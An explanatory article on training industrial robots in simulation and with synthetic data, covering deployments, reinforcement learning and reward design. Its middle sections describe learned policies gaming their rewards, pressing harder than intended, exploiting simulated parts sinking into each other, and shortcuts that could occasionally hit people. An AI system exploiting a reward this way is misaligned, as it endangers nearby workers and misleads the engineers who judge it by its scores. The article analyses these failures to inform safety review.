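# Generative physical AI in factories and warehouses: training robots in simulation and keeping the people near them safe

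## What is generative physical AI, and where is it used?

Generative physical AI refers to robots and other machines that act on the output of models that get much of their training in simulation or on generated data. NVIDIA, the chip company, has done the most to promote it. In factories and warehouses, the machines are robot arms, driverless carts and forklifts, and lately a few humanoids. Company announcements tend to combine the claim that a robot does its job with the claim that it will not hurt the people around it. These claims need separate evidence, because a robot's record of moving boxes inside a cage doesn't show whether it is safe to stand beside.

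### Programmed robots and learned ones

A conventional industrial robot repeats a fixed path. An engineer enters a series of positions, or guides the arm through them by hand, and the controller replays the path to within a fraction of a millimetre. The arm does not need to sense the parts it handles, because a fixture holds each one at the same spot and angle. However, it also does not sense a person in its way. O'Brien (2026), in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, describes such machines as typically so large and fast that factories must fence them off from workers. The other usual safeguard is a sensor that stops the robot when someone comes near, and safety standards govern how reliable that stop must be.

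A learned controller runs on a policy, a function that takes in sensor readings (camera images, joint angles, the force on the gripper) and outputs the robot's next movement many times a second. Engineers don't write this function line by line, but train it by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the robot's movements get the job done. The robot can then reach for a part that lies somewhere no engineer planned for, but its movements are harder to predict. Anyone with a conventional robot's program can work out where the gripper will be four seconds into its cycle, whereas a policy's movements depend on what the cameras pick up along the way, and nobody can check every possible path beforehand. Many robots are hybrids, in which a trained model finds the box and chooses a grip, and ordinary code handles everything after that.

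### A vendor's term

NVIDIA's undated explainer *What is Generative Physical AI?* gives the fullest account of the idea. NVIDIA argues that language models such as GPT and Llama, which learned from text and images on the internet, have little grasp of the physical world. Generative physical AI is meant to fix this by adding 3D training data from simulations of places such as factories. A robot arm that has learned to pack boxes doesn't generate anything in the usual sense, but the technology is called "generative" because NVIDIA treats chatbots and image generators as its predecessors.

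The phrase "generative physical AI" had appeared in the trade press by January 2025, in the Digital Engineering headline *NVIDIA Expands Omniverse With Generative Physical AI* (2025). NVIDIA's current explainer, *What Is Physical AI?*, drops the word "generative" and distinguishes generative AI, which makes content, from physical AI, which acts in the world.

The term "generative physical AI" covers methods from many sources. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a score for how well they worked, is decades older than the term. *A Vision-Language-Action Model Bridging Understanding and Generation to Actions* (2025) cites work from 2024 and 2025 by several groups on models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements.

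NVIDIA supplies much of the equipment, which gives it a stake in how people describe the field. It sells the computers that train the models, the Omniverse software that simulates the factory, and the Jetson computers that go inside the robot. In NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse*, Rev Lebaredian, its vice president for simulation, says that "compute is data", meaning that a developer with enough processors can generate training examples instead of collecting them. Some robot makers train on real data instead. Ambi Robotics, which builds parcel-sorting robots, trained its PRIME-1 model on 20 million real images from more than 150,000 hours of work in American warehouses.

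### From digital twin to working robot

A simulator is software that calculates how objects move and collide and how light falls on them. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular machine, production line or building. Developers can put simulated robots and cameras inside it and record what the cameras would capture. These recordings, called synthetic data, are cheap to produce, and nobody has to label the images by hand because the simulator already has the position of every object.

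A world model also predicts what happens next in a scene, often as video, but it learns to do so from examples instead of using programmed equations for gravity or friction. Developers use world models to turn one simulated scene into many variations, with different lighting or clutter, and increasingly to help robots choose their actions.

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the empty bins on the conveyor", and outputs robot actions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that these models turn camera images directly into motor commands without explicitly predicting the consequences. Some newer designs add such a prediction. NVIDIA's DreamZero predicts future camera views alongside the actions, and *A Vision-Language-Action Model Bridging Understanding and Generation to Actions* describes a model that makes similar predictions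 and was trained on more than 330,000 robot trajectories across 136 tasks.

A typical project connects the pieces like this:

1. Engineers build a digital twin of the site and place a simulated robot in it.
2. The simulator produces synthetic data, and a world model may multiply it.
3. Training on that data, on recorded human demonstrations, or by trial and error inside the twin yields a policy.
4. Developers run the policy in the twin and count its failures.
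5. They load it onto a computer in the real robot, alongside conventional control software and safety equipment.
6. Recordings from the real robot feed the next round of training.

Going from 4 to 5 is difficult because a simulated factory always differs somewhat from the real one, which is known as the reality gap. NVIDIA acknowledges in its explainer that "performance in simulation may not fully predict behavior after deployment."

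### Arms, carts and forklifts

Arms are the oldest and most numerous factory robots. According to NVIDIA, the four big makers ABB, FANUC, KUKA and Yaskawa have more than two million robots installed between them, and all four now test production lines in digital twins and have built Jetson computers into their controllers. That figure covers all their installed robots, most of which are presumably ordinary programmed machines. Arms that do use learning usually use it to perceive objects and choose a grip. Ambi Robotics, for example, uses PRIME-1 for 3D perception, package picking and quality control. Conventional code usually still plans the path between pick and drop, controls the motors in each joint and sets the order of operations in the cell. The larger and faster arms still work behind fences.

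Companies don't always keep using the systems they announce. In October 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms at once (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). According to a note at the top of the same article, dated 25 February 2026, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay.

Mobile robots carry goods across the floor. Machine learning typically helps them recognise pallets, obstacles and people, and can help direct traffic across a fleet, while conventional software handles the map, the wheels and the emergency stop. Amazon has the best-known fleet. It deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, across more than 300 facilities, and at the same time announced DeepFleet, a generative model that it expected to make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient, according to a company statement in Field Technologies Online (2025). For comparison, Amazon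 has a workforce of 1.5 million people, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*.

HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, a news aggregator, reported in December 2026 that Amazon was running a 62-billion-parameter "robot brain" on 500 machines. That would put a large learned model on one in two thousand of Amazon's million robots, though smaller trained components surely run on many more.

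Some of these vehicles can share the floor with people. Amazon's older shelf-carrying robots stay in a fenced area, but its Proteus cart moves freely. In June 2026 Amazon showed a version of Proteus that takes conversational commands (Reuters, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026). Amazon plans to bring it to European warehouses in 2027, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push* (2026).

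Driverless forklifts are a more serious hazard because they are heavy and lift loads above head height. KION, a German forklift maker, is working with Accenture and Siemens on large digital twins of warehouses for training and testing fleets of autonomous forklifts. The forklifts are for GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies. NVIDIA, which supplies the software and the onboard computers, does not say how many forklifts are in use or whether people on foot may enter their aisles. The project is best treated as still in development.

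### Humanoids

Humanoid robots do very little of the work, although they get most of the publicity. Because they have two legs, more of their control also depends on learning. NVIDIA describes how Agility Robotics, an Oregon company now called Agility, used NVIDIA's simulators to train whole-body control for its two-legged robot Digit, so that it coordinates its legs, trunk and arms while it works. Agility combines this with conventional robot control and with demonstrations by people who operate the robot remotely, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Ordinary software called Arc organises the job by mapping the building, defining the workflow and timing the handover of bins from cart to Digit to conveyor.

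Digit has the best public record of any humanoid in Western industry, though that record is short. At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic bins off mobile robots and sets them on conveyors, under a commercial agreement signed in June 2024. GXO's running total is more than 100,000 bins. *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026) places all of them in 2025. If that is right, the site averaged about 275 a day, or less than one a minute over an eight-hour shift. *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) still gave the same total in late October 2026.

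The second production site is German manufacturer Schaeffler's car-parts plant in Cheraw, South Carolina. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from a marketing blog and so a weaker source, reports that Digit carries bins of parts there and has worked eight-hour daily shifts since early 2025. It counts only the Georgia and South Carolina sites as verified, sustained work. Toyota's plant in Woodstock, Ontario, is arguably the third. After a year-long pilot, Toyota's Canadian subsidiary signed a commercial contract for seven Digits to handle bins there from April 2026, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Humanoid Deployment*.

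Amazon belongs with the pilots, although sources differ on its use of Digit. Quartz listed it in June 2026 among the customers whose facilities already had the robot, and Agility Robotics has named it among the companies "deploying" its robots. But MoveTheNeedle.news describes Amazon only as an investor that announced tests with empty bins in 2023, and New Market Pitch found testing at Sumner, Washington, but no disclosed commercial relationship. Sources also differ on the online retailer Mercado Libre. According to Demaitre, Digit was already working there in June 2026, while MoveTheNeedle.news reported in November an agreement to introduce it at a site in San Antonio, Texas.

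The same caution applies to Agility's total of nine customer sites. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company operates in nine facilities, while Demaitre wrote more cautiously of "commitments across nine". Agility's accounts suggest a small business, with 2025 sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility says the parts for one Digit 4 cost $125,000, so those sales would pay for the parts of fourteen robots.

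People may not enter the area where these robots work. All Digit models so far have had to stay behind physical barriers, Claims Journal reports, and Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, complained that no warehouse can take 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass walls. The 65,000 hours that Agility reports for Digit therefore provide evidence about handling bins, but very little about what would happen with a worker at arm's length. Agility designed the next model, Digit 5, to work without barriers and expects to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027.

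Far more robots are on order. According to GeekWire, Agility's $300 million in orders comes from one undisclosed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. GXO plans to put Digit into two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, in early 2027. It has also agreed to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

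Most humanoids in car plants are at the trial stage too. Audi is testing the Agile One, from the Munich company Agile Robots, in its Production Lab at Ingolstadt. The tasks are picking parts from bins and arranging them in the order the assembly stations need. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) calls the project a proof of concept. A photograph in Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) shows a Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. There is safety fencing behind the robot, but it isn't clear from the photograph who could walk up to it.

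China makes far more humanoids than anyone else has deployed. Its industry ministry counted over 400 models by July 2026 and wants the capacity to deploy about 10,000 units by the end of the year, Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported. In September the manufacturer UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou that aims to build more than 10,000 robots a year, some on legs and some on wheels, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Both 10,000 figures are targets or production capacities, not counts of humanoids at work on Chinese factory floors. Worldwide shipments passed 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count relayed by HumanoidMegaHub, but theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter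 growth. Factories are harder environments for the robots, and Xinhua mentions reflections and dust that disrupt their perception, and wear from continuous operation.

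## How does a robot learn in a physics simulator?

Reinforcement learning depends on simulation more than other ways of training a policy do, because a simulated robot can fall over or break a part thousands of times without damaging real equipment. Developers write a formula, called the reward function, that scores the robot's behavior, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. The policy will learn any motion that earns points, including motions nobody would want on a factory floor, so the formula needs to describe accurately what the developers want.

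### The learning loop

Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The simulator gives the policy an observation, such as joint angles, the gripper's position or a camera image.
2. The policy picks an action, such as a new target angle for each joint.
3. The simulator calculates what happens next, and the reward function scores the result.
4. The cycle continues until the robot succeeds, falls or runs out of time. The simulator then resets the scene, and a new attempt, or episode, begins.
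5. After a batch of these steps, the training algorithm changes the policy so that actions with good results become more likely.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the goal as the policy with the highest expected total reward. In slightly simplified notation, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

- π is the policy, and J(π) is its overall score.
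- t counts the time steps, starting from zero.
- sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, and aₜ is the action the policy chooses from what it can observe of that state.
- R is the reward function, which gives a number for each state and action.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.
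- Σ adds up the discounted rewards over the episode, and E takes the average over all the ways an episode could go, since starting positions and sensor noise vary.

Most projects make the adjustment in step 5 with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Of these, 60 learn from a reward, and 49 of those are listed as using PPO. The algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. PPO makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. It also limits how far the policy can shift in one update, since a big change can undo what the policy has already learned. The critic runs only during training, so developers can give it information that no real sensor would supply,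 such as the exact position of a part inside the gripper.

### What the physics engine calculates

A physics engine moves the simulated world forward in very short steps. At each step, it adds up the motor forces and gravity, finds which objects are touching or about to touch, solves for the contact and friction forces between them, and updates every speed and position. In the benchmarks of *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a training framework for legged robots, the engine runs four 5-millisecond steps for each action of a Unitree G1 humanoid, so the policy acts 50 times a second.

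Contact is hard to simulate. A robot's finger either touches a part or doesn't, and it can push but not pull, so the equations change form whenever contact begins or ends. Physics engines approximate contact to save computing time. Many let solid objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, as a stiff spring would. Abuelsamen points out that the depth of the overlap depends on a stiffness that somebody chose.

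These approximations work well for walking, because a foot makes only a few contacts with ground that is far heavier than the robot. They work less well for grasping, which involves many contacts at once on a light object. Abuelsamen cites a test in which the makers of the MuJoCo engine looked for the longest time step at which a simulated hand could still hold a capsule. That time step differed by a factor of 500 across four engines. MuJoCo did best, though its makers had an interest in that result.

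### Thousands of robots on one GPU

Until about 2021, most researchers ran the physics on ordinary processors (CPUs) and the neural network on a graphics processor (GPU), and copied data between them at every step. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) ran both on the GPU in NVIDIA's simulator *Isaac Gym*, and reported training 100 to 1,000 times faster. A GPU does the same calculation on many pieces of data at once, which suits simulating thousands of copies of one robot. OpenAI had earlier needed 30 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs to train a simulated hand to turn a cube. Isaac Gym reached similar performance in about an hour on one GPU.

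In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) then used Isaac Gym to teach ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground with slopes and stairs, compared with 12 to 120 hours for similar earlier projects. For the rough ground, they simulated 4,096 robots at once, each running for 24 time steps between policy updates. Over 1,500 updates, that comes to about 147 million time steps, or 34 days of non-stop walking for a single robot. The real ANYmal then climbed stairs with the same policy, although the researchers capped its speed at 0.6 metres a second because its map of the terrain was worse than the simulated one.

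Adding robots helps only up to a point. If the batch stays the same size, each robot contributes a shorter stretch of movement. Eventually the stretches are too short to show what an action led to, and performance drops sharply.

Those results are now five years old, and training runs have grown larger since. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, which ran 16,384 copies of a grasping task on eight GPUs at more than 900,000 steps a second, including the time spent learning. A task in which an arm opens a drawer ran at 1.6 million steps a second. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA built a GPU version of MuJoCo, MuJoCo Warp, which *mjlab* (2026) uses to run thousands of scenes in parallel. Among the robot-hand papers that report the number of copies, the median is 8,192 and the maximum is 64,000.

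Simulating simple physics now takes up only a small part of training time. *FALCON-S* (2026), an aircraft simulator, runs 19.5 million steps a second and accounts for less than 10% of training time. Factory tasks are slower to simulate because they involve contact between objects. They are slower still if the policy needs camera images, because rendering the images usually takes longer than computing the physics.

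The speeds are hard to compare because some include time spent on learning or image rendering and others don't. Abuelsamen also warns that a simulator's name no longer identifies its physics engine. A policy "trained in Isaac Lab" may have learned on NVIDIA's PhysX or on MuJoCo Warp, which simulate contact with different errors. Anyone reviewing such a policy for a factory therefore needs to know which engine and settings the developers used.

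### An example from assembly

Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained a robot arm to put an 8-millimetre peg into a socket with half a millimetre to spare. The robot's estimate of the socket's position can be up to 5 millimetres off, so it has to feel around for the hole, and if it presses too hard the peg slips in the gripper. The training set-up, all of it in simulation, looked like this:

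| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Observations | Gripper position, angle and velocity; contact force; estimated socket position; the previous action; the force threshold for this attempt |
| Action, 15 times a second | A target position and a rotation about the vertical axis, no more than 5 cm from the socket in any direction |
| Reward for closeness | Up to 0.25 from a coarse term and up to 0.5 from a fine term |
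| Bonuses | 1 for centring the peg on the socket, 1 for full insertion |
| Force penalty | 0.2 for every newton above the threshold, which varies between 5 and 10 newtons |
| Prediction penalty | Up to 1 for misjudging whether the peg is in |
| Success | The peg is centred and within 1 mm of the bottom |
| End of episode | After 150 steps, or 10 seconds |

Both closeness terms use the formula 1 / (e^(−ad) + b + e^(ad)), where d is the distance in metres between the peg and its goal. The coarse term has a = 50 and b = 2, and the fine term has a = 100 and b = 0. At 5 centimetres, the coarse term is about 0.07 and the fine term is almost zero. The coarse term therefore rewards the robot for bringing the peg towards the socket, and the fine term rewards it for closing the last centimetre.

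With a force threshold of 7.5 newtons, pressing at 12.5 newtons incurs a penalty of one point per step, more than the 0.75 that a perfect position can add. Training episodes always run the full ten seconds, but the real robot stops when the policy predicts success.

### Earning reward by dangerous motion

Noseworthy and colleagues also trained policies without the force penalty and tried them on the real arm. With the controller at a similar stiffness, the average force nearly doubled, from 5.5 to 10.7 newtons. Pushing hard is a quick way to find a hole, and nothing in the reward discouraged it. Success fell from 84% to 71%, but with 45 trials of each version that drop could be chance. The difference in force is much clearer. On a harder task, threading a nut onto a bolt, the policies trained without the penalty made the nut slip out of the gripper every time.

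A policy can also exploit errors in the physics. In *IndustReal*, an earlier project on the same kind of assembly, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) warn that a policy can collect reward when simulated parts sink into each other, which real parts can't do. They discarded every episode in which the parts overlapped by more than a millimetre and gave the others less weight the deeper the overlap. Success in simulation rose from below 40% to about 85%. On the real assembly tasks, success rates ranged from 83% to 99% over 600 trials.

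Penalties can also keep a robot from learning its task. Abuelsamen describes a robot hand that was supposed to rotate an object but learned only to hold it still when a penalty applied from the start of training. The developers had to introduce the penalty gradually.

Even a well-chosen penalty discourages a behavior without ruling it out. The complete FORGE policy, trained with the penalty, reached an average peak force of 12.8 newtons on the real peg task, above the highest threshold used in its training. In Rudin and colleagues' published weights, ANYmal earns up to 1 for matching the commanded speed and loses 0.001 for each knock of a knee or shin. With those weights, training will favor a policy that keeps up its speed even if it knocks its legs many times.

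### Rewards written by language models

Developers mostly find these weights by trial and error, but fast simulation has made it practical to automate the search. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's code, and had it write 16 candidate reward functions. They trained a policy with each, scored the policies on a separate measure of success, and gave GPT-4 the best candidate along with a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 more, so five rounds require training 80 policies.

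Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, including all 9 in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. The average improvement was 52% on a normalised scale. The headline figure is given as the share of tasks where Eureka beat the experts, 83%, but it seems to include ties. Some of the winning rewards were very different from the human ones. Abuelsamen mentions one that was negatively correlated with the expert's reward and still scored well above it.

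All of that happened in simulation, where wearing out a motor has no consequences. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a policy can often score higher by over-exerting the motors, so the search tends to favour rewards with no safety terms. The researchers therefore asked for safe behaviour in the prompt. The language model also chose the ranges for domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics during training. On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than those from a human-designed set-up. "Safe" here means stable, smooth and easy on the motors, and the instruction doesn't address the safety of bystanders.

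As of November 2026, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) still described it as an open question whether this kind of automation extends to safety-critical choices. According to Abuelsamen, Eureka's software also never adds the rewards it generates to the project's public code, so nobody can look up the formula behind a published result. A manufacturer could easily keep the reward file, and should, since it records what the robot was trained to maximize.

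### Why a high reward is not evidence of safety

The reward covers only what is in the simulated scene. The scene in FORGE contains an arm, a peg and a socket but no person, so no term in the reward concerns people. Developers can add simulated people, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that these are usually simple figures with preset movements, and that a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave.

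Success rates also don't measure how a robot does a task, including how much force it uses. When Noseworthy and colleagues ran their own version of the IndustReal method on the peg task, it succeeded 82% of the time, against 84% for FORGE. But its average force was 9.5 newtons, compared with 5.5 for FORGE, and its average peak force was 21 newtons, compared with 13.

The averaging in the formula is a deeper problem. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 100 for hitting a person. A shortcut raises the success rate from 90% to 95% but hits someone once in 10,000 attempts. On average, it gains 0.05 points per attempt from the extra successes and loses 0.01 from the collisions, so training favours it. Over 100,000 attempts, about the number of bins Digit has moved in Georgia, the robot would hit ten people. A penalty of 1,000 would rule out that shortcut, but training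 would still favour one with the same benefit that hits someone once in 100,000 attempts.

### Which skills robots learn this way

Robots learn to walk and balance mainly through reinforcement learning in simulation, because it's easy to write a reward for staying upright and moving at a set speed, and real falls are expensive. Rudin and colleagues extended their method to a simulated Cassie, an earlier two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, by adding a reward for standing on one foot. A later policy cited by He and Xu, also trained in simulation, walked Digit outdoors without further training. Robots can also learn some assembly tasks this way, because a computer model of the parts defines success exactly, but assembly is less mature. In FORGE's most ambitious test, assembling a gearbox took eight separate operations, and the robot succeeded in three of five attempts.

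Robots learn to pick up varied goods and follow spoken or written instructions mainly from human demonstrations, which is how developers train most vision-language-action models. Nobody has a formula for "tidy this shelf", but a person can show a robot what it means. Demonstrations have overtaken simulation even in research on robot hands, long a showcase for simulation. Abuelsamen counts 13 simulation-trained methods and 4 demonstration-trained ones in 2023, but demonstrations account for 22 of the 34 papers from 2025. Many systems, including Digit, combine simulation and demonstrations.

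A robot that learns from demonstrations doesn't need a written reward, but demonstrations are slow to collect. Google's RT-1 project took 17 months to gather about 130,000 of them with 13 robots. A GPU simulator can run more episodes than that in an afternoon.

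## How do generated images, demonstrations and videos become training data?

A policy that learns from demonstrations needs data that pairs what the robot's sensors picked up at one moment with what the robot did next. The internet has plenty of text and photographs but very few such pairs, so developers have to record or create them. They can render images of 3D scenes, adapt a few human demonstrations to many simulated scenes, or generate video and then work out which movements would have produced it.

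### Why real robot data is scarce

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer logs the camera images and joint angles. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that this is expensive because it ties up both a robot and a person. The operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate, and according to Potter, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

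Google's RT-1 project, which collected 130,000 demonstrations in 17 months, is the usual point of comparison. Each robot averaged about 20 a day, although Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) found in *RT-1* that a person does such tasks in two to four seconds.

Fleets have grown since then. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 Toyota robots at eight sites, which operators steered over a network for more than 80,000 hours. Only 15,952 of those hours, about a fifth, were used to train the model. The team kept 75 tasks, totalling about 38,000 hours, and then dropped episodes with delayed timestamps, sudden jumps in joint position, odd durations or corrupted video.

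The table lists some of the largest collections, with two older ones for scale. The figures for robot data come from Takanami and colleagues and from *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), which introduces ABC-130K. The figures for recordings of people come from the *Egocentric-100K* dataset page, O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026), and *GEN-1*, the robotics company Generalist's announcement of its own model.

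| Collection | Hours | Contents | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | About 100 | One low-cost arm in 24 environments | Yes |
| DROID | 350 | One type of arm in more than 500 scenes | Yes |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Two-armed mobile robots, about 200 tasks | Yes |
| ABC-130K | Over 3,500 | Two-armed stations costing $8,000 each, 195 tasks | Yes |
| AIRoA MoMa | 80,809 | One-armed mobile robots, mostly home and shop tasks | 5,025 hours |
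| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | First-person video of manual work by about 14,000 people | Yes, with conditions |
| Generalist | Over 500,000 | People wearing recording devices | No |
| NVIDIA Human-1M | 1,000,000 | First-person video with head and hand tracking | 100,000 hours |

These sizes are approximate. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists DROID at 500 hours instead of 350, perhaps because it includes recordings that others filter out. It counts just over 11,000 hours in total across nine open datasets of robot demonstrations, some of them simulated.

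The biggest collections no longer contain robots. Filming people at work is cheap, but O'Shei points out that the footage lacks the joint torques, touch data and motor limits of any particular robot. Developers have to convert the hand movements into robot movements or use the footage only to teach general visual skills. *EgoScale* (2026), a project by NVIDIA and two universities, trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of human video that it had labeled with actions.

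### Rendered images that come with labels

Rendered images are the oldest and simplest kind of synthetic data. They mainly train perception, such as the part of a forklift's software that finds pallets or people. A typical project works like this:

1. Developers collect 3D models of pallets, racks, floors and people.
2. A script places them at random and varies the lighting, the surface textures and the camera position.
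3. The renderer calculates the image that the camera would capture.
4. The simulator adds the labels.
5. Developers train a detector on the labelled images, often together with real photographs, and test it on real photographs that it hasn't seen.

The simulator calculates the labels in step 4 using geometry. A point X metres to the side of the camera and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 800, a pallet 1.2 metres wide, square-on to the camera and 4 metres away, appears 240 pixels wide (800 × 1.2 / 4). Repeating the calculation for every corner gives an exact outline. The simulator can also record the distance to the pallet, which a person labelling a photograph would have to guess.

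A detector can learn to locate real objects from synthetic images alone. He and Xu cite one from 2017 that trained on images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) cites another project in which training with randomized images gave better results than training with real data alone.

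NVIDIA argues that 3D simulation gives developers precise control over the images and so eliminates hallucinations. A renderer draws only what somebody has put in the scene, so it won't add a fifth wheel to a forklift or put the label in the wrong place, but it also won't show anything the developers left out. Liu and David warn that simulated data is usually too clean, lacks the rare events of real operation, and seldom captures real noise even when developers add artificial noise. A detector trained on a million perfectly labelled pallets could still miss one covered in torn plastic wrap if none of the million had any.

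### Many demonstrations from a few

A labelled image tells a robot where a part is, but not how to pick it up. MimicGen, introduced in 2023, produces whole demonstrations by adapting a small number of human ones to new scenes:

1. A person teleoperates a simulated robot through the task a few times.
2. Software cuts each recording into segments and ties each segment to one object. The reach and the grasp belong to the part, for instance, and the release belongs to the bin.
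3. The simulator sets up a new scene with the part and the bin in different places.
4. The software shifts and rotates each segment so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the object.
5. It joins the segments with connecting movements and runs the whole sequence in the simulator.
6. If the part ends up in the bin, the software saves the attempt as a new demonstration, and otherwise throws it away.

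Step 4 can be written as

G′ = O′ · O⁻¹ · G

Here G is the gripper's pose (its position and angle) at some moment in the human demonstration, O is the object's pose at that moment, and O′ is the object's pose in the new scene. O⁻¹ · G gives the gripper's pose relative to the object, and multiplying by O′ places the gripper in the same relation to the object in the new scene. The method involves no learning, so it is fast and easy to check.

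DexMimicGen extends the idea to robots with two arms and many-fingered hands. In some tasks, a program can replace the human demonstrator. In a 2020 project described by He and Xu, a program with access to the exact shape of a simulated cloth smoothed it by pulling its corners. A policy learned to imitate the program from rendered images. In 180 trials on a real surgical research robot, versions of that policy that used color and depth images spread the cloth over 83% to 95% of the target area.

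The value of a thousand adapted demonstrations depends on what the robot still has to learn. Research cited by He and Xu shows that camera position and the arrangement of objects matter a great deal, and MimicGen can vary the arrangement with very little extra work. They also cite a 2025 study in which success in new places depended on how many different environments and objects the training data covered, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Four people collected real data with this variety in one afternoon, and it was enough to reach about 90% success in unfamiliar environments. MimicGen can't supply that variety unless somebody adds new objects and rooms to the simulator.

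The copies also repeat the faults of the originals. If the human demonstrator always approached the part from the left, every copy does too. He and Xu warn that this kind of synthesis passes on geometric, physical and labelling errors. These include the simulator's contact errors. For example, a grasp that holds only because the simulated friction is too high still passes the test in step 6.

That test also skews the data. If the adapted movements succeed 90% of the time in the middle of the table and 20% of the time near its edge, the same number of attempts in each area yields four and a half times as many demonstrations from the middle. The policy then has the fewest examples to learn from where the task is hardest.

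### Video first, actions afterwards

MimicGen needs a simulator and at least one demonstration of the task. A world model needs neither, at least in principle, because it can generate a video of a robot doing something that nobody has demonstrated. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, express its predictions mathematically. In simplified form, the model estimates

p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

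which is the probability of each possible next camera image, given the present image oₜ and the action aₜ. NVIDIA's Cosmos is a set of such models that developers can download and train further on their own recordings. Developers also use world models to test policies.

To produce a demonstration, developers need to go the other way and find the action that leads from one image to the next. DreamGen, a 2025 method, does it roughly as follows:

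1. Developers take a video model that has already learned from a very large amount of footage, and train it further on recordings of their own robot.
2. They give it a starting image and an instruction, such as "pour the screws into the tray", and it generates a video of the robot doing this.
3. An inverse dynamics model compares frames of the video and estimates the action that would turn one into the next. It learned to do this from real recordings, in which the actions are known.
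4. The frames and the estimated actions go into the training set together, as if a person had demonstrated the task.

In another version of step 3, a model compresses the change between two frames into a short code, called a latent action, instead of estimating motor commands directly. The policy first learns to predict these codes, then learns from a small set of real recordings which motor commands correspond to each code. This works on videos of people as well as robots, since the codes aren't tied to a particular body.

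The underlying video models are growing quickly. According to Yanko Design's *Nvidia wants robots to learn before executing tasks*, NVIDIA trained DreamDojo, a newer world model, on 44,000 hours of first-person human video. NVIDIA calls this the largest dataset so far for training a world model.

However, a video model learns how scenes tend to look without learning the forces that make objects move. It can generate a box that rises with the gripper although the fingers never touched it. Step 3 doesn't require the inverse dynamics model to reject those frames, so it will output some action for them, and a policy trained on those frames and actions may stop its fingers short of a real box. Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors as a persistent problem with world models. Each predicted frame builds on earlier ones, so a small mistake early in a video can grow.

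The inferred actions can be wrong even if the video looks perfect, because video doesn't show force directly. Videos of the gentler and rougher methods in Noseworthy and colleagues' peg tests would probably look much alike, so an inverse dynamics model using only images would have little information to distinguish them.

### Mixing the sources

Developers train most vision-language-action models in several rounds, usually starting from a model that has learned from images and text on the web. They then train this model on a broad mixture of robot data, which includes most of the synthetic demonstrations, and finally on a smaller set of demonstrations from the robot and job it is meant for.

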